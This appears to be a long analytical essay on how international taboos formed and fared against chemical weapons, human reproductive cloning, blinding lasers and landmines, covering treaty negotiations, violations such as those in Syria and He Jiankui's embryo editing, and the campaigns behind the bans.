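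In 1915 Germany argued openly that gas was no worse than artillery. Iraq never made that argument, which Price and Tannenwald take as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. But the taboo gave the Iranians and Kurds very little protection. The Reagan administration, which did not want Iraq to lose the war, largely played down the attacks. The taboo was weak in 1988 if we judge it by whether other states would accept losses to punish a violation.

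Iraq did not use gas on the American-led coalition in 1991, although US intelligence expected it from the start. This suggests that Saddam Hussein used gas where he thought he could get away with it.

### What the 1993 convention added

An overview in The Conversation credits the widespread outrage over Halabja with spurring governments to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention. But negotiations had been under way for years, and the end of the Cold War did at least as much to complete them. The United States and the Soviet Union had large, ageing stockpiles that they no longer needed, and better conventional weapons to replace them. Governments began signing the convention in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997.

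| Agreement | What it prohibited | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hague Declaration, 1899 | Firing shells designed to spread gas | Gas from cylinders; wars involving a country outside the agreement |
| Washington treaty, 1922 | All use of gas in war between its parties | Everything, since it never took effect |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | All use of gas in war | Making and storing gas; retaliation, for states that reserved the right |
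| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons, even in retaliation | Use of tear gas by police; the choice of how to punish violators |

Under the Geneva Protocol an army could keep a full arsenal and train its soldiers to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention required every party to declare its stockpiles and factories and destroy them while inspectors watched. It created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, to carry out the inspections. The OPCW also visits civilian chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of another, but no party did so for at least the first 25 years.

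The convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. Chlorine is legal for purifying water, but a cylinder of it dropped on a town is a chemical weapon. The rule covers solids and liquids as well as gases, as the ICRC's *Asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases* explains, so nobody can evade it by changing the container, as Germany did in 1915 with the earlier ban on gas projectiles.

By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that its members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes, most of it Russian or American. Once its stockpile is gone, even a government that feels no taboo would have to rebuild an industry in secret before it could use gas on a large scale.

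A group of Arab states at first refused to join the convention, arguing that they should not have to give up chemical weapons while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear arsenal. The great powers had been using the category of weapons of mass destruction against these states, which now turned it on the great powers. Price and Tannenwald find it significant that even these governments defended only owning chemical weapons as a deterrent, and did not claim that using them was acceptable. Their argument persuaded few others. Today 193 states belong to the convention, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside it.

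### Syria: a stronger taboo or an unpunished crime

Syria was one of the holdouts until 2013. On 21 August that year, rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus and killed about 1,400 people by the American count. President Obama had warned a year earlier that chemical weapons were a "red line". He threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal that Syria give up its arsenal instead. Syria joined the convention, and by the following summer ships had carried away the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it had declared.

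Price argued in a blog post that October that the attack was strengthening the taboo. The government and the rebels both denied responsibility, which implied that no one seeking recognition as a legitimate government could admit to using gas. The international outcry was far louder than it had been over Iraq. Syria was giving up its chemical weapons, and no other government seemed about to use such weapons. He drew on an older argument by the scholars Friedrich Kratochwil and John Ruggie that a norm can remain valid after a violation, depending on how the violator justifies it and how others respond.

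Some commentators thought governments were defending the wrong norm. The war had already killed about 100,000 people by conventional means without provoking any foreign government to intervene. Betcy Jose argued that the gas deaths were a small part of a long list of crimes, and Charli Carpenter worried that outrage over gas might make other atrocities seem more acceptable. Price agreed that chemical weapons do not necessarily cause a worse death, but he replied that nobody had shown that governments would have done more about the bombing if they had cared less about the gas. That is a fair answer, but it also means his own claim of a humanitarian gain depended on whether the attacks stopped.

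Chemical attacks in Syria continued. From 2014 Syrian helicopters dropped cylinders of chlorine on rebel areas. In April 2017 a government aircraft attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin that Syria was supposed to have given up, and killed more than 80 people. President Trump responded by firing missiles at the air base it had flown from. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical facilities. Investigators working for the UN and the OPCW had blamed the government for several attacks before Russia used its Security Council veto to end their mandate in 2017.

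In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, a power that the drafters of 1993 had not provided for. In 2021 they suspended Syria's right to vote. Both measures added to the rule, but neither hurt the government much. Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when rebels overthrew him in a war fought mainly with conventional weapons, and he fled to Russia.

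A French court issued a warrant for Bashar al-Assad's arrest over the 2013 chemical attacks. France's highest court annulled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when the judges issued it, but the ruling allowed for a new warrant. Syria's new authorities have promised to help the OPCW find what remains of his chemical weapons programme, which may involve more than 100 sites.

Price was largely right about how governments would talk about chemical weapons. Assad never claimed a right to use gas, and his allies disputed the evidence without defending the weapon. Price was also right that few states would imitate Syria. His weakest inference was about enforcement. The 2013 agreement took away most of Assad's sarin, and he apparently learned that smaller attacks with chlorine would usually bring no military response. Syria suffered two short rounds of air strikes in eleven years,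 which is more than Iraq suffered for gassing Iranians, but they were not enough to outweigh the military advantage of gas for a government fighting to survive.

### Poisonings and Ukraine

Some governments have also used nerve agents to attack individuals. In February 2017 attackers smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the estranged half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died soon afterwards. In March 2018 someone put novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain and was living in Salisbury. He and his daughter collapsed but survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing novichok. In December 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the operation. Russia denies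 involvement.

After the Salisbury attack, more than twenty countries joined Britain in expelling about 150 Russian diplomats, and in 2019 the convention's members added novichoks to the list of chemicals they inspect most strictly. Even so, in August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight, and the OPCW confirmed that the poison belonged to the novichok family. He recovered but died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands said that laboratory tests had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body, and they reported Russia to the OPCW.

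The attackers may have chosen a banned nerve agent to frighten other defectors and opponents, since there are simpler ways to kill someone without drawing attention. If so, they were using the weapon's stigma, much as Putin did with his nuclear threats.

The allegations from Ukraine mostly involve much milder chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas on the battlefield, along with chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. In reports in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, the OPCW said that samples supplied by Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas. Its experts had no mandate to say who had used it. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services said that Russian use of chemicals, including chloropicrin, had become widespread, and the Dutch government linked at least three deaths to it. Ukraine has counted thousands of attacks.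 Russia denies using chemical weapons and accuses Ukraine of using them.

The convention lets police use tear gas on rioters but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. Unlike police, soldiers use tear gas to drive people out of a trench or dugout into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. Troops who smell gas also cannot tell at once which kind it is, and might respond with something deadlier. A ban on every chemical is clearer than a ban on lethal ones, and using tear gas is an obvious way for an army to test the broader ban.

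Western governments have imposed sanctions on the Russian units and officials they hold responsible. But they were already imposing sanctions on Russia and arming Ukraine, so the new sanctions are weak evidence of how much the taboo matters to them. In November 2023, Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council, where it had always held a seat. This is somewhat better evidence of wider disapproval, because many of the states voting were still trading normally with Moscow. However, states gave up very little by voting against Russia, and some that did so were probably objecting to the invasion rather than to chemical weapons.

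## Human reproductive cloning: a near-universal ban without a world treaty

Governments tried and failed to write a treaty against human cloning, and many have never passed a law on it, yet nobody seems to have cloned a person. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026) reported no scientific evidence of a successful attempt as of September 2026. Poison gas has almost the opposite history, since armies kept using it after governments had agreed on several texts against it. People who want to stop other technologies, including AI, sometimes cite cloning as proof that humanity can turn down something it could do, but whether it proves this depends on why nobody has done it.

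### One technique with two uses

The usual method is called somatic cell nuclear transfer. A scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all its DNA, and replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the donor. An electrical or chemical stimulus then starts the egg dividing, as if a sperm had fertilised it. After about five days it may have become a blastocyst, a hollow ball of around a hundred cells.

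Cloning for birth and cloning for research are the same procedure up to this point. A doctor trying to produce a baby would next transfer the blastocyst to a woman's uterus, while a researcher takes it apart and grows its cells into a line of embryonic stem cells. These can turn into any tissue and would closely match the donor's own cells. Supporters call the research use therapeutic cloning because they hope it will lead to transplants that the body does not reject.

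Langlois (2017) points out in *The global governance of human cloning* that for people who believe human life begins at fertilisation, research cloning is reproductive too. Many of them think it is worse than cloning to produce a baby, because they believe the scientist makes a human being in order to destroy it. The treaty failed because of this disagreement about embryos, which has little to do with cloned babies.

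### The reaction to Dolly

Ian Wilmut and his colleagues at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs. Within days President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings, asked privately funded scientists to hold off, and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to advise him.

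The commission's members could not agree on the deeper moral objections, but they agreed that trying to create a child by cloning was unacceptable at that time because it was unsafe. They recommended a federal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to prohibit cloning for both research and birth, but many senators wanted to prohibit only cloning for birth, so neither version became law. The United States still has no federal ban, though the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over any attempt and several states have their own bans.

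International bodies moved faster. In November 1997 the members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a non-binding declaration on the human genome. Its article 11 lists reproductive cloning as a practice contrary to human dignity that states should not permit. In January 1998 the Council of Europe opened for signature a binding protocol prohibiting the creation of a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. By 2017, according to Langlois, only 23 of the council's 47 members had ratified it.

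National laws vary widely. *Variations and voids*, a survey of the position in 2004, lists bans that are older than Dolly, including Germany's of 1990 and Iceland's of May 1996. Israel had a moratorium, India had only guidelines, and Ireland had a constitutional clause that might or might not apply. Britain thought its embryo law of 1990 covered cloning until a court ruled in November 2001 that the law's definition of an embryo excluded those made by nuclear transfer. Parliament passed a ban within weeks.

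Counts of countries with bans differ, partly because people disagree about whether moratoria and guidelines qualify. In about 2004, the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cited a UNESCO figure of fewer than 30 of the 191 UN members. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page from an American advocacy group, gives about 46. More recent estimates reach about 70, which would still leave most countries without a specific law.

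The ban is close to universal only as a matter of declared opinion, though agreement at that level is impressive. When the UN first debated the subject in November 2001, only Grenada's delegate, a professor of public health at Columbia University, questioned a ban. He asked for a treaty "on rather than against" reproductive cloning because a ban might drive research underground, but he withdrew the request the same morning. Two years later Grenada co-sponsored the strictest draft proposed.

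### A narrow proposal at the United Nations

In August 2001, several researchers told the US National Academy of Sciences that they planned to clone human beings. The best-known advocate was Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor who had helped a 63-year-old woman have a baby. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly the same week to begin work on a treaty against reproductive cloning.

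They deliberately kept the proposal narrow. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* explains that both countries prohibited research cloning at home but knew that the rest of the world would not agree on it. Their treaty would have left each government free to regulate research cloning as it liked. The German delegate, Christian Much, told the Assembly's legal committee that only this approach could win the race against "irresponsible researchers". He presented the treaty as a way to turn what UNESCO's members had already accepted into law, which is a nearly pure case of grafting. The committee approved the start of work without a vote, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

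The Vatican's observer was already asking for a broader ban. He told the same meeting that producing embryos for medical treatment and then destroying them was an even more serious offence against human dignity than cloning for birth.

The United States took this position in February 2002, when a special committee held its first debate. The United Nations' *In opening debate on human cloning ban, some speakers urge outright prohibition* records that the American delegate, Carolyn Willson, objected to research cloning on moral grounds and also argued that a partial ban could not work. If laboratories could legally make cloned embryos, she argued, they would soon have stockpiles of them. Someone could then implant one privately in a clinic, and no inspector could tell the pregnancy from any other. She concluded that cloning could be stopped only by banning the creation of cloned embryos.

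This was a serious argument, because making a cloned embryo is a clearer line than implanting one, and the authorities can enforce it without interfering in a pregnancy. But the argument holds only if the countries with the laboratories would join a total ban. Britain and China had made it fairly clear that they would not, and a treaty without them would not have bound their laboratories.

### How the treaty was lost

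By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries wanted the ban to include research cloning, enough to prevent a consensus. Arsanjani (2006) notes in *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning* that ten of the original sponsors, among them Italy, Spain, Nigeria and Uganda, eventually turned against the narrow approach of banning only reproductive cloning. Early in 2003 Germany's parliament also instructed its diplomats to change their position, because members disliked seeing their country promote a treaty that seemed to tolerate abroad what Germany prohibited at home.

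That autumn the legal committee had two rival drafts. Costa Rica, the United States and 43 other countries proposed a treaty banning all human cloning. The Washington Times (2003) pointed out that this would have been stricter than American law. Belgium and 13 others, including Britain, China and Japan, proposed banning cloning for birth outright and letting each country choose whether to prohibit, suspend or regulate research cloning.

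The committee voted on neither. On 6 November, Iran moved on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference to postpone the subject for two years, and the motion passed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions. According to the United Nations account, India's delegate supported the delay and said that all states wanted to ban reproductive cloning but could not agree how. Uganda's delegate replied that the matter was no less urgent than it had been in 2001. The Assembly later cut the delay to one year.

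Positions hardened during the extra year. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that a network of 63 science academies had already asked for a ban on cloning for birth that would not cover research. In February 2004 a South Korean team led by Hwang Woo-suk announced that it had taken stem cells from a cloned human embryo, and American scientists began to worry about falling behind. Stem cells also became an issue in that year's US presidential election, which made it harder for the Bush administration to give way.

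By November 2004, Costa Rica's draft had more than 60 co-sponsors and Belgium's had more than 20, but passing either by a bare majority would have produced a treaty that many important countries refused to sign. On 19 November, delegates gave up on a treaty and accepted Italy's suggestion of a non-binding declaration. The committee's chairman, Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco, told The Washington Times (2004) that it would have been "unbearable" for the world to be divided on an issue like cloning.

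The UN declaration on human cloning passed on a divided vote, and its wording is ambiguous. It asks governments to outlaw all kinds of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. This could mean that all cloning is incompatible with dignity and should be banned, or that states should ban only the kinds that are. *UN bans reproductive cloning*, in The Scientist, reports that one diplomat said the ambiguity was intentional. The French and Spanish versions say "to the extent that", which favours the looser reading.

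In February 2005 Belgium proposed a sentence calling on states to prohibit reproductive cloning outright, and other forms of cloning to the extent that they offended human dignity. The committee rejected it by 55 votes to 52, with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee recommends UN declaration on human cloning to General Assembly* (2005). The committee did add a mention of UNESCO's article 11 to the preamble. But the operative paragraphs, which set out what states should do, never single out reproductive cloning, even though it was the one practice that every delegation opposed.

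The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent. The opponents included Britain, France, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which were many of the countries best able to clone a human. Nearly all of these countries said they opposed cloning for birth, according to the United Nations record of the speeches after the vote. Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" the original initiative. Norway and Canada voted against the declaration even though they prohibited both kinds of cloning at home. Norway's delegate saw no merit in a non-binding text without consensus.

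The supporters made up 44 percent of the UN's members, above the one-third at which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest norms start to spread quickly, but no such cascade followed. The states that did not support the text were critical ones, and those that voted in favour did not agree about what they had endorsed. Russia's delegate, for instance, said in February that he had voted for the text in committee but hoped states would still leave room for research cloning.

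### What the wider ban cost

Supporters of the total ban denied that they were to blame for the failure to agree on a treaty. Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group of states that had refused any mention of human life. This complaint has some merit, because the other side had also changed its position. The French and German proposal had left out research cloning, but Belgium's draft explicitly listed regulated research as an option. Some governments that might have accepted the omission could not sign Belgium's draft.

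Most of the responsibility for the lack of a binding ban on reproductive cloning, which their opponents also supported, still lies with those who insisted on banning research cloning too. Under a narrow treaty, they could still have prohibited research cloning at home and campaigned against it abroad. Some delegates suggested a workable compromise, taken from the Council of Europe's protocol, that would have let each country define "human being" in its own law. Arsanjani reports that the supporters of a total ban found this unacceptable. They were unwilling to have the UN condemn one use of cloned embryos in a way that might seem to approve the other, which is a consistent position for people who regard an embryo as a human being.

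The dispute over which governments had given up a treaty soon lost most of its practical importance. By January 2006 investigators in Seoul had found that Hwang had fabricated his results. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto showed how to turn ordinary skin cells into stem cells without making an embryo, and most researchers took up that method instead.

Even then they could not restore their earlier agreement. A UNESCO working group recommended a treaty against cloning for birth in 2008, dropped the idea in 2009 and revived it in 2010. Langlois, who observed the meetings, saw the American, German and Brazilian delegations resist, and heard a member of the expert committee ask why Germany and Brazil now considered a treaty premature when they had thought the time was right in 2001. In 2015 government representatives finally became more open to a ban, but this led to no practical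 action.

### Kass and the defenders of cloning

Most countries have no law and no treaty binds the world, so something else must account for much of the restraint. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, thought it was revulsion, and that people were right to trust it. In his 1997 essay *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, he wrote that we feel "immediately and without argument" that cloning violates something we rightly hold dear. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, and that people have calmly accepted things that once disgusted them. But he thought anyone who demands a full justification for the horror in some cases, such as incest or cannibalism, has missed something.

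He also gave reasons. He argued that a cloned child would have the same genes as someone born earlier, and that parents who had chosen those genes might expect the child's life to follow that person's. He also argued that cloning would make having a child more like manufacturing.

Cloning's defenders replied that disgust had often been a bad moral guide. Many people were once just as certain that marriage between races was wrong, and Kass himself had opposed in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in the early 1970s. The philosopher Gregory Pence pointed to identical twins, who share their DNA and do not seem to suffer for it. A clone would differ more from the donor than twins do from each other, because the clone would develop in a different womb and grow up decades later in a different family. The lawyer John Robertson argued that the freedom to have children should cover cloning for infertile people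 who had no other way to have a genetically related child. In *Illegal Beings* (2005), Kerry Lynn Macintosh added that laws against cloning would stigmatise the clones, who had done nothing wrong. Her objection has no real counterpart for weapons, where the stigma falls on the user and the device.

These replies are strong against Kass's claim that revulsion is wise but much weaker against the claim that it is powerful.

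Gallup has regularly asked Americans since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable. The share who say it is has stayed below one in five, while opinion on several other questions about sex and reproduction has changed a great deal.

Revulsion at cloning could still fade quickly. Many people found IVF repugnant until Louise Brown, the first child conceived that way, was born healthy in 1978. The Center for Genetics and Society says that advocates of cloning are counting on opposition to weaken in the same way once a cloned baby is born. Public disgust also cannot by itself stop a cloning attempt, which needs only one clinic and a few willing clients.

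### Danger, demand and substitutes

The danger to the child is the one objection that defenders and opponents of human reproductive cloning largely share. Langlois finds that most defenders agree that trying it now would be unethical, given how often cloned animals die and the risks to mother and child. Because this objection rests on current risks, it should weaken as the technique improves.

In January 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by nuclear transfer, two macaques named Zhong Zhong and Hua Hua. One of the scientists, Mu-ming Poo, said that the technical barrier to cloning primates, including humans, had fallen, but that the team had no intention of cloning people. Using cells from a fetus, the team transferred embryos to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy monkeys. Using cells from an adult, which is how most people imagine human cloning, they used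 42 surrogates and got two babies that soon died. A clinic with similar results would have to recruit dozens of women, most of whom would miscarry or never become pregnant, and it might still produce no living child.

Still, the first step, making a cloned embryo, works in humans. A team in Oregon did it in 2013 and took stem cells from the embryos. In *‘A real mystery’*, Greely (2020) asks why nobody had even announced an attempt to make a cloned baby nearly seven years later, even though many countries had never banned it.

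Weak demand is probably a large part of why the ban has held. Most infertile couples want a child who is related to both of them, or at least a healthy one, and they can turn to IVF, sperm injection, donors, surrogates or adoption. Few would need cloning. Companies clone dogs and cats for bereaved owners at around $50,000 each, and some bereaved parents would presumably want a clone of their child. But a company that cloned humans could face manslaughter charges or lawsuits over failed attempts, whereas pet-cloning companies can simply discard theirs.

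All these forces discourage cloning, so the record can't show which of them is decisive. If cloning became as safe as IVF, preventing it would depend much more on revulsion and law, and whether they would be enough is untested.

### A false claim and a real violation

In December 2002 Brigitte Boisselier announced the birth of a cloned girl named Eve. Boisselier ran Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlians, a religious movement whose members believe that extraterrestrials created human life. She never produced the child or a DNA sample, and scientists dismissed the story. Politicians condemned it anyway, but even an apparent violation did not get the two camps at the UN to agree. The announcement's main effect may have been to hurt cloning's reputation by giving ambitious scientists another reason to avoid a goal associated with the Raëlians.

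The case of He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, is a better test, although he edited embryos and did not clone them. In November 2018 he revealed that he had altered a gene in embryos that became twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child from an edited embryo was born later. This was heritable genome editing, which means the children can pass the change on to their descendants. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics already had a simple way to prevent a father from infecting a child at conception, so the experiment exposed the girls to unknown risks for very little benefit.

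He had hired a publicist and recorded videos, apparently expecting admiration. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement calling the experiment crazy. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he and his collaborators had forged ethics documents. China then amended its criminal code so that implanting an edited or cloned human embryo carries a sentence of up to seven years in prison. A breach of the rule on editing thus led to a tougher law on cloning too, which supports the idea that a violation can strengthen a norm.

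The case gives less reason to trust scientists to police each other beforehand. Several American researchers knew of He's plans, and some advised him against them, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities. The rule he broke was also less strict than the one on cloning. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies had said that trials of heritable editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions, so a scientist could persuade himself that the time had come. He claimed to be following such guidance.

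On paper, governments are fairly strict about editing human embryos. Genetic Literacy Project's *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (2021) reports a survey of 106 countries, 96 of which had relevant policies. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, a few of them with exceptions, and no surveyed country expressly allowed it.

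### Companies that want to reopen the question

In 2025 several American startups began to openly challenge the rule on embryo editing. Preventive, based in San Francisco, raised about $30 million from backers including Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics, co-founded by the entrepreneur Cathy Tie, also set out to correct disease genes in embryos. Both companies said they would do safety research before attempting a pregnancy. Neither could lawfully attempt one in the United States at present, because since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so. In May 2025 three professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on such editing.

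These companies can point to parents who carry a serious hereditary disease and present editing as another form of preventive medicine. The medical need is smaller than it sounds, because most such parents could avoid passing on the disease by having a clinic test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. But that need is enough to attract investors, and nobody has found comparably sympathetic customers for cloning.

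The closest thing to a commercial case for human cloning is growing cloned bodies without working brains as a source of spare organs. According to press reports in 2026, the founder of a Californian startup had pitched this idea, though the company denied that it was pursuing it. Such a body would have no childhood or sense of identity to harm, so most of the usual objections to cloning would not apply. Kass's objection still would, and the idea would test his claim about revulsion much more severely than cloned babies have.

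## Blinding lasers, landmines and the bans that failed

Accident played a large part in creating the taboos on nuclear weapons and gas. The campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel landmines in the 1990s were more deliberate. In each, organisations picked a weapon, gathered evidence against it and pressed governments to give it up. These campaigns are therefore the best evidence on whether people can build a taboo on purpose.

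Efforts to ban blinding lasers and landmines both began under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The treaty has a general framework and separate protocols on particular weapons, and governments can add new protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so one government can block any proposal.

### A ban on lasers that blind

Armies have long used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, and a strong enough beam destroys tissue that doctors cannot repair. Sweden proposed banning lasers designed to blind people as early as 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. Sweden tried again, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) who took part in the later negotiations, recalls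 in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC held four meetings where experts examined whether companies were likely to make blinding lasers and what the beams did to the eye. Opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so at one meeting surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other battle injuries. The last meeting included 37 officials from 22 countries. They disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited deliberate blinding, but most wanted a new protocol.

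The usual argument against a weapon, that it harms civilians, was little help against blinding lasers. A soldier can aim a laser at one enemy, and it doesn't kill him. The ICRC had to rely on the older rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and Doswald-Beck found that many officials doubted there was any limit on how much an army could hurt enemy soldiers in combat. According to the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was legal.

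In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure called *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a cover picture of First World War soldiers blinded by chemical weapons. The ICRC was grafting its case directly onto the taboo against gas, inviting readers who already believed gas was wrong to feel the same about a weapon that hardly anyone had seen. Medical associations, veterans' groups and the World Blind Union joined the call for a ban.

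By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol and only the United States opposed having one. That spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, in a leaflet that said it would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks this news helped the campaign, because officials could no longer tell themselves that the weapons were a long way off. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had already written to the government in favour of a ban, and in July, 51 members of Congress signed a similar letter.

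On 1 September 1995, three weeks before the CCW's review conference opened in Vienna, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently and would support an international ban. The campaign had clearly prompted the review that led to this decision, but the United States also had a selfish reason to agree. A Pentagon briefing described the ban as a chance to stop a dangerous new weapon from spreading, and cheap blinding rifles would have seriously threatened a military with so many expensively trained pilots.

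The protocol of October 1995 prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye or to someone wearing glasses. The delegates disagreed about what "specifically" meant. The French thought it limited the ban to weapons with no other purpose, which would have let armies keep any blinding laser that could also damage equipment. The Americans said the ban also covered weapons for which blinding was only one of several purposes. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the American meaning into the text.

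Britain and the United States also worried that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder could face war crimes charges. The final text therefore puts the duty to avoid such injuries on governments, which must take "all feasible precautions", including training. It exempts accidental blinding by other military lasers, even those aimed at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser aimed at binoculars doesn't damage the binoculars but blinds the person holding them. She argues that the exemption can't cover this, though a government could easily claim it does.

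Ten countries wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require inspections. Austria did persuade the others to ban transfers, by warning that a party might otherwise sell the weapon to a country that would use it.

Armies gave up very little. The US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser during the Vienna conference, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its product. Everyone kept range-finders, guidance lasers and devices that dazzle people temporarily. An ICRC press release in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998) called the laser ban the first since 1868 on a weapon that armies had not yet deployed, but the 1899 ban on gas shells was an earlier example. Lasers weren't entirely new to war either. British warships had carried a dazzling laser in the early 1980s, and American forces had taken two types to the Gulf War without using them.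 *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) reports that the ICRC cited an American soldier who lost his sight in that war after seeing a flash from an Iraqi bunker.

No army has openly fielded a weapon for blinding people since then. The ban has succeeded, but armies probably gave up little by accepting it, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Nobody has had to choose between breaking the ban and losing a battle, so it is impossible to say how strong the stigma is.

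### How campaigners got a treaty on landmines

Governments had called the Vienna conference to tighten the CCW's rules on landmines. Nearly 70 non-governmental organisations followed the talks, according to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, but the delegates finished only the laser protocol. Laser weapons were still prototypes, whereas dozens of armies had stocks of mines and plans that relied on them.

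An antipersonnel mine explodes when someone steps on it or touches a tripwire. It costs a few dollars and can maim a farmer decades after a war ends. In October 1992 six organisations, including Human Rights Watch and groups that fitted artificial limbs and cleared mines, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Jody Williams, an American activist, coordinated it.

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (Price, 1998) examines how these campaigners changed governments' views of their own interests in national security, where outsiders usually have little influence. They began by making the problem visible. ICRC surgeons who had been treating mine victims in countries such as Afghanistan and Cambodia published what they saw, and the organisation estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Campaigners constantly repeated this figure and the claim that more than 100 million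 mines lay in the ground. Both were rough estimates, and later surveys suggested that the mine count was much too high. Campaigners also used photographs of children who had lost their legs, which were harder to dispute.

Campaigners then tied the ban to rules that armies already accepted. The laws of war forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and a buried mine cannot distinguish them. Some campaigners also called mines weapons of mass destruction in slow motion, to give a device that usually injures one person at a time the stigma of the UN's category. Speakers at a press conference recorded by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, said that the treaty's drafters took its ban on using mines "under any circumstances" directly from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

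The most important change, which Price's title describes, was that the burden of proof moved from campaigners to the military. At first campaigners had to show that mines did unacceptable harm. By the mid-1990s they were asking generals to show that mines were worth that harm, and the generals had surprisingly little evidence to offer. In 1996 the ICRC published a study of 26 conflicts since 1940 by Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier, who found little evidence that antipersonnel mines had affected the outcome. That April, fifteen retired American commanders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had led the coalition in the Gulf War, told President Clinton in an open letter that a ban would be militarily responsible.

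The resumed CCW talks ended in May 1996 with a weak compromise that mainly required armies to use mines that detectors could find or that switched themselves off. Supporters of a ban decided to leave the forum, which worked by consensus, so governments that opposed a ban could no longer block one. In October the Canadian government invited like-minded countries to Ottawa, where the foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by asking them to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban.

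The United States joined the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for Korea, a long delay and permission to keep some mines that protected its anti-tank weapons. The other delegates refused, and Clinton would not sign. Sympathy for the cause was at its height because Diana, Princess of Wales, who had walked through a minefield in Angola that January, had died the day before the talks began. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty. Williams, in *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, counts 121 and says the treaty proved that small and middle powers could achieve such things by working with civil society.

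By leaving the CCW, the landmine campaign got a treaty with a clear rule and no exceptions, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join it. Supporters of a total cloning ban faced a similar choice a few years later. They stayed in a forum where their opponents could block them, and they got no treaty.

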